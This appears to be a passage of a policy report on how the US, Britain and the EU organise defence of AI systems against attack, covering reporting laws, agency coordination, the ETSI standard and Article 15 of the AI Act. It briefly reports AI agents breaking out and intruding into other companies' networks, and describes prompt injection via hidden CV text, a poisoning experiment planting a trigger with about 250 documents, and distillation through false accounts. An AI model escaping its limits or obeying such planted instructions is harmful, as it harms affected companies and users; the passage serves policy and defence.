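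Warner's 2026 draft also covers weaknesses that the government itself discovers. Under a 2017 policy called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies review the flaws they find and decide whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret, usually for use in espionage. The draft would require them to evaluate whether the process suits weaknesses in AI systems and whether it would overwhelm developers with notifications. If the NSA found a way to hijack a popular model, it would have reasons both to warn the developer and to keep the flaw secret.

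Reporting would remain voluntary under both bills, even though the 2026 draft would fine developers at least $100,000 a day if they released a frontier model without first giving the NSA's centre access to it. Congress has passed neither bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats, Warner's party, take control of both houses in January 2027. This may improve the chances of a third attempt.

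### The 2015 information-sharing law

When a company does not report an attack, it is often because its lawyers objected. They may worry that sharing information with competitors will break antitrust law, that monitoring a network will break wiretapping law, or that a customer will obtain the report and sue. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (separate from the agency CISA) removes much of this risk for companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the Act's protections, which also preserve trade secrets and legal privilege, exempt shared information from public-records requests, and limit federal agencies to using it for cybersecurity.

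The law's coverage of attacks on AI is less clear. The internet address from which someone attacks a model's server is a standard threat indicator. A list of false accounts used for distillation might be one too, or a court might treat it only as evidence that customers broke their contracts. A transcript of an agent that misbehaved unprompted is even harder to classify, because there is no attacker. The October practices encourage companies to share such transcripts but, as National Law Review notes, do not address privilege, so a cautious lawyer might advise against sharing them.

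The law has also become unreliable. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days before Trump signed another extension on 3 February. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that this extension applied retroactively. Companies that had kept sharing information were therefore eventually protected, but they could not have counted on that at the time. In September 2026 Congress passed another stopgap extension, to 11 December.

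Most members of Congress seem to want a long renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked one because he wants it to include a free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House included an extension to 2035 and a definition of AI in its version of the annual defence bill. In November, thirty-five business associations asked negotiators to keep the extension, but the Senate had not yet begun to debate its own version of the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

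As of 23 November, the cyber information-sharing law was still due to expire on 11 December, according to a countdown in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). To prevent a lapse, Congress would need to finish the defence bill or pass another stopgap by then. A lapse would also affect the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Industry groups told House leaders in July that the administration itself considered the clearinghouse dependent on the law's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

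### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

The best argument for mandatory reporting is how AI companies behaved after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI and others disclosed further breakouts by their agents, often weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. These companies are well staffed and closely watched, so smaller ones are unlikely to have done better. Delay also matters more here than with many software flaws, because an attack that works on one model may immediately work on its rivals.

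A 2022 law passed by Congress will require critical infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, CISA can require reports only from civilian federal agencies.

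AI developers will not know whether they are covered until the final rule is issued. Because the law concerns cyber incidents, even a covered developer whose agent had broken into another company's network could argue that the other company had suffered the incident and should report it. The government would then hear from the victim but perhaps not from the company that knew the cause.

A duty to report attacks on models would be hard to write. A public chatbot may face thousands of jailbreak attempts a day, and reporting them all would overwhelm the agency that received them. A developer may not discover poisoning for months, if ever, whereas a hospital knows when criminals have locked its files. The 2022 law partly allows for late discovery by starting the 72-hour reporting period when the company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, but this gives careless companies a reason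 not to look very hard.

Requiring companies to report attacks could also discourage voluntary sharing. The companies that helped write CISA's playbook did so because they trusted officials with embarrassing details, and they may say less once the same details could prove that they missed a deadline. Sharing about near misses would probably fall the most, since only the company knows about them. The White House task force seems to share this concern, since in November it discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

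A narrow reporting duty seems the better choice. A developer would have to report stolen weights, or an agent's intrusion into another company's systems, because those events are rare, serious and fairly easy to recognise. Reporting jailbreaks and near misses could stay voluntary, with legal protection that does not expire every few months. Courts may meanwhile create a looser duty. National Law Review predicts that the October practices will be used to judge whether a company acted reasonably, so a developer that ignored them might have to defend itself in court, but only after someone had suffered enough harm to sue.

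## Coordination among the US agencies

A developer that discovers the theft of its model's weights can tell the NSA's centre, CAISI, CISA or the FBI. These agencies need to share information and avoid each questioning the same engineers. Coordinating them falls mainly to a few White House offices, most of which have no formal authority over the agencies. In October 2026 Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, and the Justice Department formed its own task force.

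### Four kinds of arrangement

A lead agency in the full sense can give the others orders. A convening body brings agencies together and may make recommendations, but each agency decides for itself. An agency with a duty to consult must ask for another agency's opinion before it acts, but does not have to follow it. Informal cooperation depends on staff who choose to work together, so it may end when one of them changes jobs.

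Suppose CISA wants to advise hospitals to keep AI agents away from patients' letters, while the NSA thinks strict controls would be enough. A lead agency could choose between the two positions, while a convening body could only bring the agencies together to discuss them. A duty to consult would let the NSA object before CISA published its advice. Informal cooperation might amount to a phone call between former colleagues.

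Presidents use the word "lead" more loosely. Trump told the Treasury to lead the creation of the clearinghouse for software flaws, but the Treasury secretary cannot order the NSA to contribute a flaw to it. Naming a lead doesn't guarantee a result either. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI Action Plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security, together with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office, to set up an AI information-sharing centre. More than a year later, the centre does not appear to exist.

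| Body | Kind of arrangement | Main part in AI security |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Duty to consult | Advises the president; comments on most work under Order 14409 |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Duty to consult; joint lead on computing | Comments on the classified benchmark; helps plan computing for national-security agencies |
| National Security Council | Review; authority through a committee | Reviews joint strategies; one of its staff chairs the Committee on National Security Systems |
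| Super Intelligence Force | Convening body | Recommends policy to the president |
| Justice Department task force | Convening body within one department | Sorts out overlapping cases |
| NSA's centre and CAISI | Informal cooperation | Work together on evaluations of models |

None of the bodies in the table can give orders on every aspect of defending AI systems against adversarial attack. The Committee on National Security Systems comes closest, but its authority covers only classified, military and intelligence systems.

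### The White House offices

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to be the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Horizon reports that under Order 14409, other officials consult the director at nearly every step, including on CISA's binding directives. The director could point out that a draft directive does nothing to protect agencies' chatbots, but this would not oblige CISA to rewrite it.

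The order gives the Office of Science and Technology Policy a similar advisory role. Its director has more say over the roadmap for national-security computing, which he leads with the budget director.

The National Security Council traditionally coordinates security policy for the president, but Order 14409 gave it no role, and its cyber staff reportedly had little part in drafting the order. The council has a larger role under the June memorandum on AI and national security, which directs the national security adviser to review several documents, including the joint strategy on AI risk, before agencies publish them. Marco Rubio was both national security adviser and secretary of state in the summer of 2026, which probably left him little time for the details of model security.

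Formal roles are a poor guide to influence in the White House. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach that Trump adopted in the order. David Sacks, who had already left as the administration's AI adviser, reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version. An agency may therefore consult everyone it is required to and still lose an argument to someone not mentioned in any order.

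### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. He said it would coordinate both the federal government's effort to keep America ahead in AI and its dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

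The chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Hindustan Times reports that the charter names three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law
- Emil Michael, under secretary of defense for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce

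Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

Judging by the biographies in Mint, none of the four leaders made a career in cybersecurity. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, and Michael and Kupor came from technology companies and venture capital. The Force therefore depends on specialists elsewhere, though this may not be a great handicap for a group that has to settle disputes among agencies.

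The Force's legal basis is thin. ExecutiveGov writes that Trump directed its formation in Order 14434, the order on the term "Super Intelligence". STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) describes that order only as a change of terminology and dates the Force from the announcement five days later. The second account seems more accurate, since the order's known provisions concern wording. The Force therefore appears to rest on the president's decision and its own charter, so he or a successor could dissolve it as easily as he created it. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a durable, congressionally authorised strategy. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

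According to press reports on its charter, the Force will study AI risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, along with biological threats. It has 120 days to report to Trump on these risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The Force is also expected to look at how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to incidents.

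One item in the charter directly concerns attacks on AI. The Force is to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Such a requirement could cover theft of model weights and, unless the Force recommends a threshold, every jailbreak attempt on a public chatbot.

The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days are counted from Trump's announcement. But the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting, and *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says that the 120 days began then. The report would then be due on 12 February.

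At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside advisers. The council will evaluate risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity and dual-use applications, and in "model control and accountability". Horizon lists Sacks as the council's co-chair, and the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as members. They know the industry well, but it is odd for people with large stakes in AI to assess how far the government should hold developers accountable. Sacks would also help write advice for a body in which he takes part.

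When the Force met again on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and exchange cybersecurity information, CNA reported. The administration did not release the standards. The Force does not appear to have published any recommendations by early December.

### Clayton's other jobs

Clayton took on a third post in November, filling in as National Cyber Director after Sean Cairncross left. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, to succeed Cairncross. A White House official told MeriTalk that Davies could not hold the post temporarily while she awaited confirmation, so she is advising Clayton in the meantime.

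Clayton is now both National Cyber Director and director of national intelligence, which changes what the consultation duties in the June documents mean. The officials who maintain the classified benchmark must consult him as National Cyber Director. As director of national intelligence, he shares responsibility for the joint strategy on AI risk and has a seat on the Committee on National Security Systems. If these bodies disagree, he can take the disagreement to the Force, which he chairs.

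Clayton is therefore the closest the government has to a single lead on AI security, although nobody has formally given him that role and he cannot give CISA orders. In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, a former CISA official told Sabin (2026) that the arrangement could concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that Clayton intends to serve only until the Senate confirms Davies. He may hold all three posts for a while, because the White House had not said when it would send her nomination to the Senate.

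At the Defense Department, Davies suspended outside assessments under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification and began a review of the scheme, which Congress had named as one basis for the department's future rules on protecting the AI it buys. The suspension may spare small contractors an expensive audit, but it also leaves the department relying more on what suppliers say about themselves.

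### CISA's absence from the Force

Critics noticed immediately that Trump had left CISA out of the Force's leadership, and *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) raised the point the day after the announcement. Four weeks later, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was still missing from public discussion of the Force, and that experts said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result.

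CISA does not appear to have joined since. The White House has not published a full list of members, and the press has not named CISA as one. CISA may contribute through the Homeland Security Department, which it belongs to and which the Force is supposed to coordinate with. But when a White House official listed for MeriTalk the offices Clayton had worked closely with as chair, the list included the NSA, the Treasury and the Pentagon's research officials, but not CISA or CAISI.

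The omission matters because the Force is studying sectors that CISA already advises. If the Force wants to find out whether small water utilities could spot a poisoned AI model, CISA's regional staff should know whom to ask, but a Pentagon research office probably would not.

There are at least two explanations. The first is political. In CyberScoop's *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said he sensed "no appetite" in the White House for mentioning CISA to the president, because of Trump's past hostility to the agency. Trump nominated a director a week later, so the reluctance evidently had limits. The second explanation is that CISA had too few people to contribute. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, President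 Obama's cyber coordinator, said in May that CISA would normally help policymakers understand the threat and industry's response but lacked "the bench strength".

CISA is outside the Force but still works with its usual partners. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that on 2 December it joined the NSA and the National Cyber Director's office in a statement on AI models that can find weaknesses in cryptography. The three had assessed recent discoveries with the AI companies concerned and found no immediate and widespread threat. The statement was about attacks that use AI, but it shows that the agencies can still agree on a technical judgement without a lead agency imposing one.

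### The Justice Department's task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche created the Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, and the Justice Department announced it on 5 November. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, and Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general, are to chair it on his behalf. The FBI, the National Security Division and six other parts of the department send representatives. The task force takes over the staff and open matters of an AI task force that Blanche's predecessor, Pam Bondi, announced in January.

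The task force is mainly concerned with people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents and fraudsters. Blanche also wrote that American leadership in AI must "be safeguarded against compromise" (quoted in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026), which suggests that the task force may deal with attacks on AI systems too. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, he also wants to keep important AI technology away from "bad actors", who would seem to include thieves of model weights.

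The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle, so that it may notice when cases are connected. For example, a prosecutor in San Francisco might be investigating a man who opened thousands of false accounts with an AI company while the National Security Division in Washington is investigating the foreign laboratory that pays him. Arresting him early could warn the laboratory.

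The memorandum asks fairly little of prosecutors. They "should" notify the task force when it asks, but the process must not slow their cases, and they can skip it in an emergency. The task force's main strength is that it is run by the attorney general or officials he has chosen. He can settle a dispute between two parts of his department, whereas Clayton has to persuade cabinet members. But Blanche has no authority outside the department. If the NSA wanted to keep watching the foreign laboratory and prosecutors wanted to charge it, the task force could only negotiate.

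The task force is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It could, for example, tell Clayton's group that companies are reporting thefts too late for investigators to preserve the evidence. Bracewell concludes that its practical effect is not yet known.

### Staff and money

The agencies have fewer staff to coordinate their work than they had two years ago. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that about 1,000 people, nearly a third of the workforce, left CISA in the first months of Trump's second term, and that virtually all of its senior officials left. The administration then proposed a fiscal 2026 budget that would have cut the agency from 3,732 positions to 2,649.

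The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in September 2026 that CISA's staff for work with the chemical industry had fallen from 214 to 52, according to Evans (2026), in *Trump Picks Palantir’s Security Chief To Run CISA*. That is a loss of about three-quarters, though the chemical sector may not be typical. There seems to be no report by the GAO or an inspector general on how well the agencies coordinate their defence of AI systems, so the evidence on coordination comes mostly from journalists, former officials and congressional hearings.

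Witnesses at a House hearing in April said the cuts had made it harder for CISA to work with companies. Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026) highlights departures from the Stakeholder Engagement Division, whose staff maintain those relationships. Many of CISA's long-standing infrastructure partners no longer trust it to give guidance or help, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*.

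The administration is now rebuilding CISA. In late November the White House said that the agency had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more in the coming months. Nick Andersen, the acting director, gave larger numbers, saying that roughly 400 candidates were already in the hiring or clearance process and at least 600 further hires were planned. If all of them joined, they would roughly match the number who left at the start, but a new recruit would lack the contacts that a departing official had built over ten years.

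CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. On 9 November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir, who appears never to have worked in government. Senators of both parties oppose him, and Democrats can block him once they control the Senate in January 2027.

CAISI is much smaller, with about $15 million this year. Its exact headcount does not seem to be public. The Office of the National Cyber Director has only a few dozen staff. It has shrunk under Trump, and some of its AI staff left around the time of the June order. The Treasury has far more people, but Horizon found little public information about which of its offices would handle its new AI duties.

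The NSA is the exception, with one of the largest groups of cyber specialists in the government. This gives it an advantage whenever officials decide who should take on a new task, whether or not the task belongs in an intelligence agency.

Trump has also told Kupor's personnel office to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts for national-security work. The office's US Tech Force has separately hired nearly 500 engineers from companies to secure government systems. Shared pools like these could help several agencies without a merger, provided enough of the engineers understand how models learn.

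### Whether one agency should lead

The first argument for a single lead is that experts are scarce. Few people can design an adaptive test for hidden instructions, and the NSA, CAISI and CISA could all use them. If each agency builds its own team, the government may end up with three teams that are too small, each with its own managers. The staffing figures support the claim that experts are scarce, but they are weaker evidence of waste. Nobody seems to have measured how much work the agencies duplicate, and the NSA's centre and CAISI already share some of their work.

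Concentrating the experts in one agency is also risky. If CISA had been the sole lead in January 2025, the departure of a third of its staff would have damaged the government's whole defence of AI. Because the work was shared, the NSA and CAISI could carry on.

Supporters of a single lead agency also point out that companies have too many agencies to deal with. A developer that suspects distillation might ask the NSA's centre for intelligence, CAISI for technical help and the FBI for an investigation, and explain the same server logs each time. A large developer can hire former officials who know whom to call, but a company with thirty employees may not call anyone. This complaint is persuasive, but a shared reporting desk would address it without giving one agency power over the rest, as long as the desk passed each report to the right people quickly.

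Some problems are not the responsibility of any agency. If someone poisons a diagnostic model that private hospitals use, CISA can advise the hospitals, CAISI can study the model and the FBI can look for the attacker, but none of them has to find out which other hospitals are affected and make sure they stop using the model. A lead agency would at least have to answer for that omission. It might not be able to do much more, because many of these gaps exist where the government has no legal power over private companies, and only Congress can grant that power.

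The argument also assumes that the lead would have enough authority and support to do the job, and naming one would not guarantee either. Congress created the post of National Cyber Director to give the president one main adviser on cybersecurity, yet five years later a former senior official told Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place".

Opponents can add that the agencies differ for good reasons. The NSA's director and CISA have legal powers over different systems, and putting both under one agency would probably take a new statute. If an intelligence agency took charge, it might gain more power over domestic systems than Congress would accept. If a civilian agency did, it would have to direct work that many of its staff were not cleared to see.

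Open and secret work also suit different users, as in model testing. One agency could have both an open team and a secret one, but its leaders would have to decide every day how much the secret team could tell the open one, and out of caution they would usually choose to share less.

Rival agencies can also check each other. The NSA has an interest in keeping some flaws secret for espionage, and the Commerce Department has an interest in making American models look good. If one played down a weakness, the other might find it. This works only if both have access to the model and are free to disagree. CAISI lacked that freedom when the administration stopped it from publishing.

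There are strong objections to a merger, but they are much weaker against a single reporting desk, with one official responsible for finding someone to handle each problem. The hard part would be choosing where to put the desk. CISA is the natural choice because it already receives reports from companies and will soon run the mandatory reporting system for infrastructure, but it has lost many of the people who would take the reports. CAISI understands models but has very little money. The NSA has the staff, but some companies would hesitate to contact an intelligence agency first.

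## How Britain, the European Union and other governments divide the work

No other large government has put all of this work in one agency either. Britain's arrangement looks most like the American one. Britain's cyber agency is part of an intelligence service, a separate institute tests models, and both rely mainly on developers' consent. The European Union instead legally requires companies that build certain AI systems to make them resistant to attack, although much of that requirement does not apply until December 2027.

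### Britain's three bodies

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, advises government departments and companies. Its slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, describe it as the national technical authority on cyber security but "not a policy department or a regulator". The NCSC led the 2023 guidelines with CISA, and in December 2025 it warned that developers may never fully cure prompt injection. It compared the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers learned to stop SQL injection by separating commands from data, which language models cannot reliably do. The NCSC therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed, and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

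The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the most powerful models, often before release. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, then renamed it and added a team on criminal misuse, as Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it has over a hundred technical experts.

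The institute measures what models can do, as it did with Kimi K3, but it also studies how people attack them. In October 2025 it published a poisoning experiment with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and added documents to the training data that taught them to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Developers therefore cannot rely on a large training set to prevent this kind of attack. The backdoor was harmless, though, and more dangerous behaviour might be harder to plant.

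The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the British government announced in November 2024, is a partnership rather than an agency. GCHQ, the NCSC, UK AISI and the defence ministry's scientists work with universities and companies to study threats to AI systems and the effects of AI on national security. It began with about £8 million of public money. LASR comes closer than the NSA's centre does to the research role that the US Senate proposed in 2024 and Congress dropped.

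British officials divide the work by task, whereas American law divides much of it by who uses the system. If a university team found that a certain phrase made a popular model leak its users' documents, LASR could pay for research into the cause, UK AISI could check whether newer models had the same weakness, and the NCSC could warn companies that use the model. The same three bodies would handle the weakness whether it appeared in a bank or a government department.

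The tasks still overlap, especially when an attack is under way. The NCSC and UK AISI are jointly planning how to respond to incidents that involve AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government thinks such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies it usually plans for.

None of the three bodies can order a company to fix a model, but regulators with other main duties have some power over the consequences of an attack. For example, if a hospital's AI assistant leaks patients' letters, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can fine the hospital for poor security, whether the attacker used a hidden instruction or a stolen password.

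### The move to the Cabinet Office

In July 2026 the government abolished the technology department, which had run UK AISI. AI policy and dealings with the institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* reports that the institute moved there too. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) says other functions were spread across several departments. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport was one of the four bodies that issued October's announcement on AI agents, so some of the cyber work may have gone to it.

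The NCSC remains part of GCHQ, which answers to the foreign secretary. The testers still answer to a different minister, even if they and the NCSC disagree about, for example, whether a model is safe to connect to hospital records.

Those ministers will soon have a committee where they can settle the matter. Prime Minister Andy Burnham is creating an AI Cabinet Committee and will chair it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. By convention, a cabinet committee's decisions bind all ministers, so it should have more authority than Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which can only make recommendations. But the committee will also deal with the economic side of AI, so it may spend little time on attacks on models.

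UK AISI has a new home, and in October the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is roughly ten times CAISI's budget for this year, though the British sum may be spread over several years.

### The code of practice and the European standard

Before its abolition, the technology department wrote the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) with the NCSC's help. The code has 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but neither is legally binding. The principles are mainly for developers, "system operators" who deploy a model, and "data custodians" who control its data. A company that only resells models is probably outside the code.

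The British government always meant the code to become an international standard. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* describes how the code passed to ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing. Britain could use this route after leaving the European Union because ETSI is not an EU institution. National standards bodies, including the British Standards Institution, commented and voted on the text. The resulting standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), took effect as a European standard on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

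The standard keeps the 13 principles and most of the code's wording, including a stray reference to "the voluntary Code". Its requirements are easiest to judge by considering particular attacks.

To help trace poisoning, developers must document where their public training data came from, and they should record each page's web address and the time they copied it. If someone alters an online encyclopedia page for two hours to plant a trigger, a developer with these records can check whether it copied the page during that time. This helps the developer decide whether it needs to retrain the model.

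Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they give to others. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Like a digital signature, it reveals later tampering but not a backdoor that was already there.

Developers must give model weights "proportionate protections" if the weights could be confidential. They must also make it harder to attack a model through its public interface, for example by limiting how fast customers can send queries. Such limits slow a rival who wants to distil the model, unless the rival spreads the queries over many accounts.

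The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but no requirement mentions it by name. The most relevant requirement limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs for its function. The operator of an assistant that pays suppliers could comply and still have the invoices stolen through a hidden instruction.

The standard does better on weaknesses that nobody can repair. A developer that cannot resolve a threat must tell the operators, who must tell their users. A hospital would then learn that its model sometimes follows hidden instructions, and could avoid using it on patients' letters instead of waiting for a patch.

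The ETSI standard requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are built to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Taken literally, this is impossible, because nobody can guarantee it for the models in wide use. Another provision allows for some extra risk remaining whatever controls a company applies. An auditor would presumably look for reasonable effort, and ETSI has a separate specification on how to assess compliance. Without such a specification, two auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

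### Parliament's call for a single regulator

On 14 September 2026 a joint committee of both houses of Parliament called for an AI law and a single AI regulator. It was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions, but several of the gaps it identified also matter when somebody attacks a model.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* explains that existing laws apply mostly when someone uses a system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. In the case of the leaked letters, the hospital answers to the ICO, although only the developer could have trained the model to resist the hidden instruction. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop the release, and developers work with UK AISI only if they choose to. The rules are also scattered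 among at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

The committee wants one independent body that people could contact about any AI system. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the proposed body could test systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, order dangerous products off the market, and punish companies that break its codes of practice. The committee would also give UK AISI a statutory basis and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing.

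The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". At a hearing in February, regulators asked for more money and closer cooperation, and warned that new powers alone would not be enough. A new regulator would also need the same rare specialists as the NCSC and UK AISI, and might hire them away. These are good reasons to build the regulator slowly, but more cooperation among 13 regulators would still not let any of them examine an unreleased model.

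In November a second committee, covering business and science, also asked for a regulator, but one separate from UK AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. It could order a company to pause dangerous training or have outsiders verify its safety claims. Developers might be more open with testers who cannot punish them, but probably not if the testers pass everything to the regulator.

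The government has not accepted either proposal. Privacy International complains in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for answering the September report passed with no commitments. Narayan has promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and ministers' immediate plan is to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours.

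The bill could help to prevent the theft of model weights from a data centre that it covers. It would do less to stop a model from following instructions in strangers' emails, because it places duties on those who run essential services and their infrastructure. The Cabinet Office says the government is considering changes to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses but has not settled the details.

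### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has the general AI law that the British committees want. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the AI Act as a broad law that sorts systems by risk and imposes heavier duties on the riskier ones. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, decide on loans or help run critical infrastructure.

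Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must resist outsiders who try to change its use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The article lists the AI-specific attacks that a developer has to address where appropriate:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates a ready-made component used in training
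- adversarial examples, or inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- exploitation of flaws in the model

Where appropriate, the developer's measures must prevent, detect and respond to these attacks, and repair the damage. The list of attacks is much less open to dispute than the US definition of counter-AI. For example, it covers the doctored input itself, not just the attacker's efforts to learn what would work.

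Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, and an applicant hides white text in his CV that tells the model to rank him first. Recruitment is a high-risk use, and the hidden text is an input designed to make the model make a mistake. The company would need to show that it had considered this attack and taken suitable measures, such as removing invisible text before the model reads the CV, but Article 15 does not require it to stop every such attack. Because the article includes the words "where appropriate", a regulator would have to judge whether the company had done enough.

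The duty does not apply yet. The Act was to apply it to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as lifts. A system on sale before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to release insecure products before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

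Many of the systems that people attack will never come under Article 15. A general office assistant that reads email is not high-risk, even if it can access many invoices. Cars have their own EU safety rules, so the Act affects a model that misreads stop signs only indirectly. The Act also excludes AI that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the NSA's director has more power over such systems than over any others.

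Once the duty applies, authorities in each member country will enforce it, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a company follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for the purpose, regulators must presume that its system complies with the requirements the standard covers.

Following EN 304 223 does not by itself bring that legal benefit. A committee of two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards that will underpin the Act. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says that experts from that committee helped align its work with ETSI's, and presents EN 304 223 as a way to support the Act's security provisions. Until the EU recognises the standard, following it is useful evidence of care, but a regulator could still ask for more.

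### The largest general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the Act has imposed separate duties on developers of large general-purpose models. The strictest apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer may argue otherwise and the Commission may add smaller models.

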